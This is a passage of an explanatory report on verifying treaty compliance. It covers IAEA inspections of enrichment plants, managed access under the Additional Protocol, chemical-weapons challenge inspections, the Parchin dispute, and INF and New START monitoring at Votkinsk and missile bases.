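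Once inside, inspectors look for undeclared feed or withdrawal equipment and for changes in how the cascades are connected. They may hold a radiation detector against the pipes to check the enrichment of the gas. They compare the hall with albums of reference photographs to spot changes. Because these albums are sensitive, they stay at the plant in a locked enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authority, so neither side can open it unnoticed. Detailed drawings can stay on site under the same arrangement.

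Hosts limit what inspectors can see. A plant may have a fixed inspection route from which inspectors can see the pipes they need to check but not the proprietary equipment. The IAEA advises plant designers to sort activities in the hall into those the inspector performs, those the inspector may watch, and those the operator should conceal. It accepts shrouding with curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of a particular spot would not protect the secret well enough. Designers can also cover instrument displays that would reveal how the machines run. Hosts and national authorities generally refuse surveillance cameras in the halls, but temporary ones are common outside, where operators connect cylinders to the process and disconnect them.

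The restrictions work best if the designer plans for them. Durst and colleagues recommend colour-coded, clearly labelled pipes that an inspector can trace from end to end, and no hidden basements next to the hall. Under the Additional Protocol, a host can also ask for managed access, meaning agreed limits on what inspectors see or do. If the host hides too much, the inspectors may be unable to reach a conclusion. The matter can then go to the Board of Governors. Usually, the two sides clarify the limits and the inspectors return.

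Since 1996 inspectors have also taken environmental swipes in the halls. They wipe a surface with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, which looks for particles of uranium enriched above the declared level. Such particles are hard to remove completely, so a swipe can reveal activity from weeks before the visit. The technique suits a host with secret machines because the dust on the cloth does not reveal the shape of a rotor. The IAEA's inspection criteria also allow for inspectors to draw gas from the cascades, but Durst and colleagues found that hosts seldom let them.

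The IAEA reported that an unannounced inspection of Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023 found two cascades connected in a way that differed substantially from Iran's declaration. Swipes taken at the time contained particles enriched to almost 84%, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60%. Iran attributed the particles to an unintended fluctuation, and the agency later accepted that its evidence was not inconsistent with this. Unannounced access still allowed inspectors to detect an undeclared change to the pipes, which the cylinder accounts might never have revealed.

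How often inspectors visit a plant matters as much as what they do there. If visits came at random times, a plant with 14 visits a year would have a 68% chance of at least one in any 30-day period. With four visits a year, the chance would be 28%, which is low given the IAEA's aim of detecting the production of highly enriched uranium within a month.

Hosts and inspectors can agree to more frequent inspections when the proliferation risk grows. In December 2024, Iran accepted more frequent and more intensive inspections at Fordow, a week after the IAEA reported a sharp rise in enrichment there (Murphy 2024, *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports*). Monthly output of uranium enriched to 60% was to rise from 5–7 kg to at least 35 kg. The arrangement lasted about six months, until the attacks of June 2025. After the attacks, Iran also stopped sending the agency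 reports accounting for its nuclear material (IAEA 2025).

### When accounting is too slow

Large plants pose a further difficulty because misuse could produce bomb material before routine checks could detect it. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) calculates that misuse of a single unit, with an eighth of the capacity of a commercial-size reference plant, could yield 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium a month.

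The figure comes from a calculation for a model plant and leaves out the time an operator would need to prepare, but it shows why a monthly stocktaking may come too late. Inspectors could follow the procedure perfectly and find the discrepancy at the next scheduled visit, but by then it could amount to enough material for more than a dozen bombs. Four to fourteen hall visits a year would not reliably detect it sooner.

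The IAEA has therefore turned to instruments that stay in the plant and measure continuously. An online enrichment monitor sits on a pipe that carries gas to or from a whole unit. A gamma-ray detector measures the amount of uranium-235 in the pipe, and pressure and temperature sensors are used to work out the total amount of gas. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the enrichment. The monitor can sit outside the cascade hall, where it cannot observe the centrifuges.

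An earlier device, the continuous enrichment monitor, indicated only whether the gas was highly enriched, and plants made little use of it. By 2016 the newer type had passed its qualification tests and the IAEA was beginning to install it, including in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. Goldston and colleagues wanted to combine such monitors with continuous weighing of the cylinders, so that inspectors could check the uranium balance almost as it changed. They noted that the scales would belong partly to the operator, so the agency's measurements would not be fully independent.

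False alarms are the other worry. The reference plant would need 24 monitors, three for each of its eight units. If each gave one false alarm a year, the IAEA would have to investigate one about every two weeks, and might have to request sudden access to a hall each time. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who face frequent false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the system off. Goldston and colleagues likewise say that unattended devices must have extraordinarily low false-alarm rates and should be installed only where needed. Reliable instruments could also benefit operators by letting them ship product cylinders without waiting for an inspector.

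Testing such equipment in a working plant is awkward because every trial brings outsiders and new electronics close to the machines. Urenco, which once turned inspectors away from its Almelo plant, now has a centre for this work at Capenhurst. The centre was launched in August 2024, and the IAEA and others can use it to develop verification technology and train people to use it (Urenco, 2024). It occupies a decommissioned centrifuge plant and was due to be fully operational in 2025 (World Nuclear News, *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst*).

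### Brazil's panels at Resende

In 2004, Brazil tested how much a host may hide from inspectors as it prepared to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. When IAEA inspectors arrived in April, much of the equipment was behind walls and coverings. They could move around outside and watch uranium arrive and leave, but Brazil would not let them see many of the centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*.

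Brazil said it was protecting a new centrifuge design from industrial espionage. The design used two magnetic bearings where others had one, which Brazil considered a commercial advantage. Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* (2005) that Brazil also worried two hours' notice would be too short to cover the machines before inspectors came in. It therefore left the covers up permanently. Short notice is valuable to inspectors because it also gives an operator little time to remove evidence.

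The IAEA objected that it needed to see the centrifuges to be sure nobody could divert anything from the plant, and it asked for the same kind of access elsewhere. By October, however, Brazilian officials said the agency had stopped requesting "total and unrestricted access". Brazil offered to show the pipes and valves and keep the other components behind panels. Inspectors visited on 19 October and again in November. On 25 November, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei announced an agreement in principle that would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*.

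The detailed terms were never fully public. Squassoni and Fite understood that Brazil could keep hiding the bearings in the first of four planned modules but would have to redesign the casings for the later ones. The plan also added seals and surveillance at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades. IAEA officials were reportedly confident that this was enough.

*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, written in October before the agreement, argued that a screen would make it difficult to rule out a connection to a hidden supply of uranium. Brazil had a precedent, since the IAEA had for years allowed its navy to shield centrifuges at a pilot plant, but that plant was small, so any discrepancy in its accounts would have been small too. The article calculated that the announced starting capacity at Resende would be enough for five or six warheads a year if Brazil chose to make them. Iran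 was planning a much larger plant and could demand the same treatment, and the treaty gave no legal ground for refusing.

The article also doubted that Brazil was motivated by fear of a leak, because the IAEA had a long record of keeping commercial secrets. It suggested that Brazil more likely did not want inspectors to recognise where the machines came from. Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge expert wanted for selling blueprints to Iraq, had been arrested in Brazil in 1996, and there was some evidence that he and others had helped the Brazilian programme. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. Squassoni and Fite treated the foreign origin as a persistent rumour and saw no evidence that Brazil wanted a weapon.

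The compromise addressed the first criticism better than the second. With the pipes and valves in view, and extra surveillance where gas entered and left, inspectors had a reasonable chance of noticing an undeclared connection. But they could not tell whether the panels hid a Brazilian design or a stolen German one. An agreement that limits inspectors to what they need to verify can also protect secrets that the host has no right to keep. This limitation was probably acceptable to the IAEA, whose main task at Resende was to confirm that uranium stayed in peaceful use, but governments trying to trace the black market in centrifuge designs lost a possible source of evidence.

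## Short-notice inspection of military and other sensitive sites

Inspectors at Resende knew where the centrifuges were because Brazil had declared the plant. A government that wants to break a treaty is more likely to do so at an undeclared site, such as a military base, where most of the secrets may have nothing to do with the treaty. Two agreements from the 1990s, the IAEA's Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, allow inspectors into such sites at short notice and let the host limit what they see.

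The Additional Protocol was a response to the IAEA's failure to find Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991. Iraq ran part of the programme in buildings next to ones that IAEA inspectors were visiting (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, vol. 1, 2010). The IAEA's agreement with Iraq largely confined inspectors to certain points in declared facilities, and they received little information about nuclear work anywhere else.

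### Where inspectors may go under the Additional Protocol

Under the protocol, the IAEA can make extra visits, known as complementary access, to look for undeclared nuclear activities or resolve doubts about a state's declaration. What inspectors may do depends on the location, according to the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*.

| Place | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot let them in |
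|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a declared nuclear site, or a decommissioned facility | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals | No alternative: the state must give access |
| Declared uranium mines and certain other places holding nuclear material | Look around, count and measure the material, check records, take samples | No alternative: the state must give access |
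| Declared research sites and equipment factories outside nuclear sites | Look around, take environmental samples, use detectors, check production and shipping records | The state must try to satisfy the agency by other means |
| Anywhere else the agency names | Take environmental samples; look around and use detectors only if the samples leave the question open | The state must try to satisfy the agency at adjacent places or by other means |

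An undeclared military base would come under the last row, where inspectors have the fewest rights. They may swab surfaces, but they can look around only if the results do not settle their question. If the state is "unable" to open the base, a term the protocol does not define, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency without delay, and may offer samples from a neighbouring location or other evidence.

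The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already visiting a nuclear site can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The notice must be in writing and give the reasons for the visit and the planned activities. If something in the declaration looks wrong, the agency gives the state a chance to explain before asking for access, unless it thinks the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

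Article 7 covers managed access. A state can ask for limits on three grounds: to stop proliferation-sensitive information from spreading, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. Physical protection means the guards, fences and alarms that keep thieves away from nuclear material. The agency must agree arrangements with the state, but these may not stop the agency from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear materials and activities" at that location. For example, a host might cover a machine whose shape is a trade secret, but it could not stop inspectors from swabbing the floor around the machine if they needed the swab to rule out undeclared uranium.

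### What governments feared

A committee of IAEA member states negotiated the protocol between July 1996 and April 1997 and argued at length about how much notice inspectors would have to give. The agency's staff had proposed no notice for places on a site where inspectors were already working. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the review, record that Algeria wanted at least 36 hours for every location and Egypt wanted 48. Syria and Saudi Arabia later suggested 48 or even 72 hours. Argentina pointed out that getting into private property could take more than a day.

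The staff replied that it would be unreasonable, for example, to make an inspector in a control room wait 24 hours to find out what was behind a door. In field trials, inspectors had reached the place they asked to see within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. Countries that volunteer for a trial probably have little to hide, so the figure is better evidence that fast entry is practical than that a reluctant host would allow it.

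Governments also disagreed about the grounds for managed access. The staff's draft allowed limits on access only for safety and commercial secrets. Germany wanted to add proliferation-sensitive information, above all centrifuge technology. Others proposed broader terms: Australia suggested "national security", Germany "classified" information and Mexico "confidential or restricted" information. The Netherlands objected that a state could label anything it wanted as classified. The United States supported managed access, which it had used in its own arms control inspections, but warned against making everything subject to it. Australia came to doubt "national security" because governments would interpret the phrase differently, and the committee left out all these broader terms.

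Ordinary military secrets at a base, such as the performance of a radar, do not fit any of the three grounds well. To protect them, a state without nuclear weapons would have to stretch the meaning of physical protection, or argue that it could not give access and then offer an alternative.

The committee divided the decisions between the state and the agency. The state decides, for example, which information is commercially sensitive, and the agency decides which activities it needs to carry out regardless. Greece wanted to write the agency's power into Article 7, but the chairman thought this unnecessary because everyone already understood that the agency had it. The power therefore rests on the meeting records, and a state in a dispute could point out that it isn't in the article. Rosenthal and colleagues also found nothing in the records about how the state and the agency should agree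 on limits when inspectors give only two hours' notice. States may tell the agency in advance where they expect to want managed access, which would help, but they don't have to.

### Challenge inspections of chemical weapons sites

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including military and undeclared sites, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's inspectors carry it out, and none of them may be a national of either country. The accusing state can ask to send an observer. The host may refuse the observer, but the inspectors' report will record the refusal.

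Part X of the convention's Verification Annex sets the timetable for inspecting an undeclared site. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the full text of Part X.

| Deadline, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 hours after | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
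| 24 hours after | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after | The host brings the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after | The host gives access inside the requested perimeter |

Even with the minimum notice, a host can have five days (12 + 108 hours) between learning of the inspection and letting inspectors into the site. The inspection then lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. Inspectors get into declared sites much faster, so the host has more time to prepare at undeclared sites, where secret production is most likely.

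Much of the delay is for negotiating the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. The host may propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole requested area. Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002) summarises a workshop of 28 experts who discussed why a host might want a larger area. A larger area could keep inspectors further from a sensitive building while they waited, or give the host more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's line becomes the final perimeter.

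While inspectors wait, they can work in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They can sample air, soil and waste water, film the exits, and check departing vehicles under managed access. They are not allowed to search people or private cars, so an employee could drive out with incriminating documents.

Once inspectors are inside, the host may take measures to protect national security, a justification that the IAEA's members refused to write into their protocol. For example, Part X allows staff to remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. The host can also ask inspectors to test samples only for the presence or absence of chemicals on the convention's lists. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

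The host can also propose random selective access, in which inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of the buildings or rooms to enter. In the workshop's fictional case, they could enter 5 of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, picked at random. If the violation were in one room, they would have a one in three chance of entering it. If it were spread over three rooms, they would have about a 74% chance of entering at least one. The method suits rows of identical storage bunkers better than laboratories, where each room may have a different use. Several participants wanted inspectors to walk through the building with all the doors open before they chose.

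Limits on chemical analysis can also greatly reduce what inspectors learn. At the strictest of five settings, the software on their instrument shows only whether one of the most tightly controlled chemicals is present. The chemist can't tell a full match from a partial one, or even whether the machine is working properly. The software also misses any agent not on the convention's lists. Workshop participants preferred to leave the analysis unrestricted and let the host's experts watch.

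A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' report assesses how much access and cooperation they received, so other governments will learn if the host hid too much.

### Practice inspections at military sites

Several governments tested these ideas before the convention was finished. Britain held six practice challenge inspections at government-owned facilities over two years, and a minister told Parliament that the aim was to demonstrate compliance while protecting national security (Hansard 1990). A British official later summarised the lessons of such exercises for Tucker's workshop: "No building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided". Access would be limited, and staff would have to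 prepare the site carefully.

West Germany reached a similar conclusion after a trial at an air force ammunition depot in August 1989. Inspectors combined random checks with expert assessment of indirect signs. According to its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990), the inspectors could dispel the suspicion of chemical weapons with fairly high certainty without requiring the host to disclose sensitive information.

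These findings are mainly about whether an innocent host can clear itself and keep its secrets. They are much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a guilty host with five days to prepare. In the early trials, a government's own people also played the inspectors. Later trials included outsiders. For example, participants from the OPCW and other countries took part in a simulated inspection of a British defence site in June 1999 (Hansard, 1999). But the teams in such trials usually had about ten people, and a large base might need thirty or more.

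The exercises also exposed problems that the treaty's drafters could hardly have resolved in the text. Inspectors grew suspicious when a host seemed too helpful, because they felt the host was steering them. Hosts at US military sites tended to make their briefings as uninformative as they could. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three quarters of what they heard.

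In one British exercise, the person playing the accusing state's observer had a list of intelligence to collect, so the hosts confined him to a small room. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. The hosts were right to worry about him, but confining him made them look guilty.

### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although governments have often accused each other of breaking it. By the time of the 2002 workshop, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran without requesting an inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still called such a request "uncharted territory" two years after the Douma attack. The voting rules can't explain this reluctance, because an inspection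 goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours.

Tucker suggested that governments want to protect their intelligence sources and fear that the accused state will request an inspection in return. A government requesting an inspection must submit the information behind its suspicion, which could reveal an informant or an intercepted call. It also risks an embarrassing result. Workshop participants thought a guilty government would almost certainly refuse entry to a building full of chemical weapons, because refusing would do it less political harm than being caught. An inspection that went ahead would therefore probably produce only indirect evidence, which the public might take as an acquittal.

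Who has to make the accusation probably also matters. IAEA staff choose where to request complementary access, and they do so more than a hundred times in a typical year. OPCW staff cannot start an investigation, as the Director-General reminded the Executive Council in October 2025, so a challenge inspection needs a government willing to accuse another by name. Successive review conferences have told the staff to stay ready for one, according to a July report by OPCW (2025). A procedure that nobody has used in nearly thirty years may still deter some violations, but a government planning a violation has little reason to expect an inspection.

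### The American exclusion

The United States can restrict IAEA access on national security grounds, which the model protocol does not allow states without nuclear weapons to do. Its Additional Protocol, signed in 1998, contains the full model text and two extra provisions. The national security exclusion lets it keep the IAEA away from activities of "direct national security significance" and from places or information associated with them. The other provision lets it admit inspectors under managed access instead. The United States alone decides when to use either provision.

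The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) explains that the U.S. government would not, for instance, let the agency take environmental samples at current or former weapons production sites. It planned to use managed access at places where civil and secret work went on side by side. The measures agreed with the IAEA for such places closely follow the list used for chemical weapons inspections, including covering equipment and logging off computers.

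The United States signed its protocol voluntarily, mainly for reciprocity. In 1967 President Johnson promised to accept the same safeguards that the United States asked of others, except on its weapons programmes. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations considered that offer critical to winning over West Germany and Japan, which could otherwise have feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and spare American competitors. Many governments asked for the same commitment in the 1990s, and the committee believed that a strong model protocol had depended on American acceptance. The committee was recommending ratification, so it had reason to stress the benefits. But Rosenthal and colleagues also concluded that states would not have approved the protocol unless the nuclear-weapon states had been willing to accept some of its measures.

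This reciprocity covered the burden on civil industry. An American fuel company would have to make declarations and might be visited, much like a German one, but an American weapons laboratory would not have to admit any inspectors. Governments worried about commercial disadvantage could accept that, but it did not address the concerns of a government that mainly feared foreign inspectors on its military bases.

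### Parchin

The best-known dispute over access to a military site concerned Parchin, a large complex south-east of Tehran. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a steel chamber there in 2000 for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons. Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005. On the first visit, Iran let them choose one of four areas, and they picked five buildings there to sample. The samples showed no nuclear material. The agency did not identify the building suspected of housing the chamber until 2011.

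The IAEA asked to visit that building in early 2012, and Iran refused for more than three years. Iran had applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily only until 2006, so the agency could not use the protocol's 24-hour rule. Soon after the request, satellite images began to show extensive work at the site, including demolition and soil removal.

In July 2015, alongside the nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA reached a separate arrangement for Parchin and kept its terms confidential. The Associated Press published what it described as a draft, under which Iranian experts would supply photographs, videos and environmental samples, using the agency's containers and seals. Iranian technicians took the samples that September. Iran's atomic energy organisation said no inspectors were present. The IAEA said it had monitored the process, reportedly by camera, and could confirm that the samples were authentic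 and came from places of interest to it. On 20 September its Director General, Yukiya Amano, entered the building with his head of safeguards. They found no equipment inside but saw signs of recent renovation.

In its final assessment, in December 2015, the agency reported two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. It considered two particles too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The samples and satellite images did not support Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives. The agency also concluded that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. In June 2016 the Wall Street Journal reported that US officials thought the particles were probably connected to past weapons work.

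Critics said that Iran had in effect inspected itself. Olli Heinonen, who had led the IAEA's investigation of Iran until 2010, could think of no similar concession to any other country. The agency's defenders replied that it mattered little who took the samples if inspectors chose the spots, watched the swiping and controlled the samples afterwards. The arrangement resembled the 1981 idea of having plant staff carry sealed detectors through an American cascade hall, and it had the same weakness, because it depended entirely on remote monitoring. Since the terms were secret, outsiders had to rely on the agency's assurance that the monitoring was good enough.

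If the monitoring worked as the IAEA described, the delay probably did far more damage to the evidence than having Iranian technicians take the samples. Even if IAEA inspectors had taken every sample themselves, they would have been sampling a building that Iran had had more than three years to clean and rebuild.

### Telling a restriction from obstruction

Both agreements let a host hide some things, so hiding something can't by itself count as obstruction. The cases suggest a better test, which is whether the evidence inspectors can still collect would look different if the host were cheating. Covering a radar console with a cloth passes this test if inspectors can swab the rest of the room, since uranium work would probably have left traces there. The long delay at Parchin fails it, because after the renovation inspectors could easily get the same result whether or not the host had cheated.

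Renovating a building before an inspection can make a clean result much less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors think there is a 50% chance that a building once held uranium experiments. If it did, swabs would find traces 90% of the time, and if it did not, they would find none. A clean result would then lower the probability to about 9%. If renovation had cut the chance of finding traces to 30%, the same result would lower the probability only to about 41%.

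The host can't be the only judge of whether a restriction is acceptable. In the Additional Protocol negotiations, governments understood that the IAEA would decide which activities it needed, and in a challenge inspection the inspectors report on the access they were given. The US exclusion has no such check. In a country that had promised not to make nuclear weapons, it would amount to obstruction, because inspectors would see the same thing whether or not it hid a secret weapons programme. The IAEA can accept it from the United States because the treaty doesn't require the agency to rule out a weapons programme there.

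## Monitoring factory gates and counting covered warheads

Inspectors can sometimes learn what they need to know without examining anything secret. They can watch a factory's gate to check whether a forbidden missile has left, or count the shapes under a cover to check how many warheads sit on a missile. The United States used both methods with the Soviet Union and then Russia for most of the period from 1988 to 2020.

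### The gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Votkinsk plant had assembled one of them, the SS-20, and would continue to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official US history, the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. American negotiators worried that an SS-20 could leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister.

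The treaty (U.S. Department of State, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*) therefore allowed American inspectors to monitor the plant's exits for 13 years. Up to 30 of them could work there day and night and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant. Any vehicle able to hold the banned missile had to leave through a single gate with one road and one rail line.

The United States had no factory in the same position, so for reciprocity it offered a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. The first 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, and 21 Soviet inspectors reached Magna the same day.

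The two governments set detailed working rules in December 1989, in a *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*.

| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles the inspectors could look inside | Railcars, and trucks with a cargo section, at least 14 m long | Any that could hold cargo at least 3.25 m long and 1.02 m in diameter |
| Check on a declared missile or stage | Measure the canister and X-ray part of the missile | Look at the stage and measure it; no X-ray |
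| Shorter or smaller vehicles | Leave after an external measurement | Leave after an external check |

The plant told the American inspectors at least 30 minutes before a large vehicle arrived, and declared whether it contained a missile. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened and look at the missile inside.

The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, needed to show only the length of a missile's second stage. That stage was 2.87 m long in an SS-20 and 3.07 m in an SS-25, so inspectors could tell the two apart. The memorandum limited the image to the second stage and a narrow margin at each end. Each pixel covered 7.2 mm, so the 20 cm difference spanned about 28 pixels, while much finer details of the design would not show.

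Soviet staff marked on the railcar where the beam should start and stop, and could shield the rest of the missile. They fixed radiation detectors to the outside of the car, and both sides read them afterwards. If the beam had strayed beyond the agreed area, the Americans had to erase the image while the Soviets watched and then scan again. Both sides received paper copies of the final image.

The host could examine the inspectors' equipment and exclude portable instruments that could do anything unrelated to the treaty. The inspectors' radios were limited to one agreed frequency. UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq lacked comparable safeguards against the hidden antennas that US technicians reportedly installed there.

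### The dispute over the X-ray machine

CargoScan was the last part of the system to be ready. In February 1990 the Americans declared that it was working and that every departing missile now had to go through it. The Soviets disagreed and had questions about how data was stored on magnetic tape, the operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about how X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details the image might reveal.

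A railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory on 1 March, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building at the gate, where they watched it together for eight days. On 9 March the Americans used their right to have the canister opened and saw the three stages of an SS-25. The Soviets then removed the railcar and sent two more missiles out without scans, over American objections.

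The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, but Washington classed the incident as an "ambiguity" in the treaty rather than a violation. Experts from both governments spent five days at Votkinsk settling the procedures, and scanning began by the end of the month.

The right to open canisters gave the Americans another way to check the missile while they argued about the X-ray machine. But it could not have replaced the X-rays for long, because a working machine could check every missile, while opening canisters at random could miss a disguised one. For example, if 80 missiles left the plant in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, opening eight canisters would give a 10% chance of finding it. With ten disguised missiles, the chance of finding at least one would rise to about 67%.

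### From the gate to the missile base

The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons also provided for gate monitoring, and American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until it expired in December 2009. New START, which took effect in 2011, did not continue the practice. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) suggests that the expense and greater trust between the two countries may explain this. Reciprocity probably mattered too. The United States no longer made missiles that would have given Russia an equivalent factory gate to monitor, so only Russia would have had foreign inspectors living outside its factory.

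Critics thought New START gave up too much. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* listed the earlier treaty's main verification measures and judged that only two had survived relatively intact.

New START improved the counting of warheads. Under START, each type of missile counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked only that a missile did not exceed it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that inspectors now checked the actual number. Each missile also had a unique identifier so that the other side could track it. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

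Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight at other places, such as storage sites and facilities for eliminating missiles. A warhead inspection at a missile base went as follows:

1. The visiting side announced that a team was coming, but named the base only after the team had landed. The host then had to stop moving missiles in or out of the base.
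2. At the base, the host declared how many missiles were deployed there and how many warheads each one carried.
3. The inspectors chose a missile.
4. The host's staff exposed the front of the missile and put covers over the reentry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere.
5. The inspectors counted the covered shapes and compared the number with the declaration.
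6. If the host said that an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.
7. Both sides signed a factual report, which could record anything the inspectors found ambiguous and the host's reply.

The order mattered because the host had to declare a warhead count for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose. If a country had 500 deployed missiles and 100 of them carried more warheads than declared, ten random counts would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If only five missiles carried extra warheads, the chance would be about 10%, but the country would also gain much less by cheating.

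### What the covers hid

The covers concealed the exact shape of the reentry vehicles, but an oversized cover could have hidden an extra warhead. An American draft from the negotiations, leaked as the U.S. Department of State's *Cable 09STATE95978* (2009), let the host use separate covers or one hard cover with a tower for each warhead. Each cover or tower had to be too small to hold more than one reentry vehicle of any type the host deployed.

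The two countries had already had to settle such details under START. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), the United States reaffirmed that each Trident II missile carried no more than eight reentry vehicles. In 2007, according to a statement published by the U.S. Department of Defense, the two sides dealt with a 2.29 m long Russian cover for the SS-25. Russia was to add measurements, visual checks and seals so that inspectors could confirm how its staff had fitted the cover.

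The neutron detector could reveal a concealed warhead because plutonium gives off neutrons. An earlier version, designed for the INF Treaty, helped inspectors tell permitted missiles from banned ones inside their canisters, according to Sandia Lab News. Under START and New START, inspectors used the same measurements to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports that American inspectors first used a newer model in Russia shortly before February 2018. Inspectors learn nothing about how a warhead is built from a reading no higher than the natural background. However, a weapon containing only uranium would be much harder to detect this way, because uranium emits far fewer neutrons.

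New START inspectors did not have to confirm that the covered cones were real warheads. The treaty limited the number of warheads, so a host that put a dummy under a cover would only have used up part of its allowance. This made the treaty much easier to verify than a promise to dismantle warheads, under which a host could gain by presenting a fake.

### The end of inspections

The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before pausing them in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in 2021 but did not resume inspections, and in August 2022 Russia formally barred them. According to Ritter (2022), a former UNSCOM inspector, Russia said the United States was seeking an advantage by demanding access for its own inspectors while denying access to Russian ones. The United States denied keeping Russian inspectors out.

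The State Department reported in January 2023 that Russia was not complying with the New START treaty. Russia suspended its participation the following month, mainly citing Western support for Ukraine, and in June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on weapons. Without inspections, each had to judge the other's compliance largely from satellite images and other intelligence, which can show the number of missile silos but can't easily show the number of warheads inside them.

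New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not include inspections. When the treaty expired, President Donald Trump rejected an extension and called for a new, modernised agreement. Later that month, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. By then, neither side had counted the other's warheads on site for almost six years.

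### Why both sides accepted the checks

Inspectors asked narrow questions, and the two sides could agree in advance on what evidence would answer them. At Votkinsk, the length of one missile stage was enough evidence, so the Soviets could work out exactly what the Americans would learn from an X-ray and shield everything else.

Because the banned missile's size was known, most vehicles also needed no further inspection. A vehicle too short to hold an SS-20 could leave once inspectors had measured it, whatever it carried. A limit on the data leaving an AI developer's network would use a similar principle, since model weights are a very large file.

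Reciprocity gave each host a reason to treat its visitors well. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to see the conditions for themselves. But reciprocity did not require identical burdens. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The two sides had agreed to what Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* calls "reciprocity of results". The Soviet inspectors at Magna were watching a plant that no longer made the banned motors, so their presence probably mattered more politically than as a source of information.

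Reciprocity also made the system fragile, because inspections could stop even if the covers and the counting worked. Once Russia argued that access had become unequal, it could present its refusal to admit inspectors as a defence of the treaty's principle of reciprocity.

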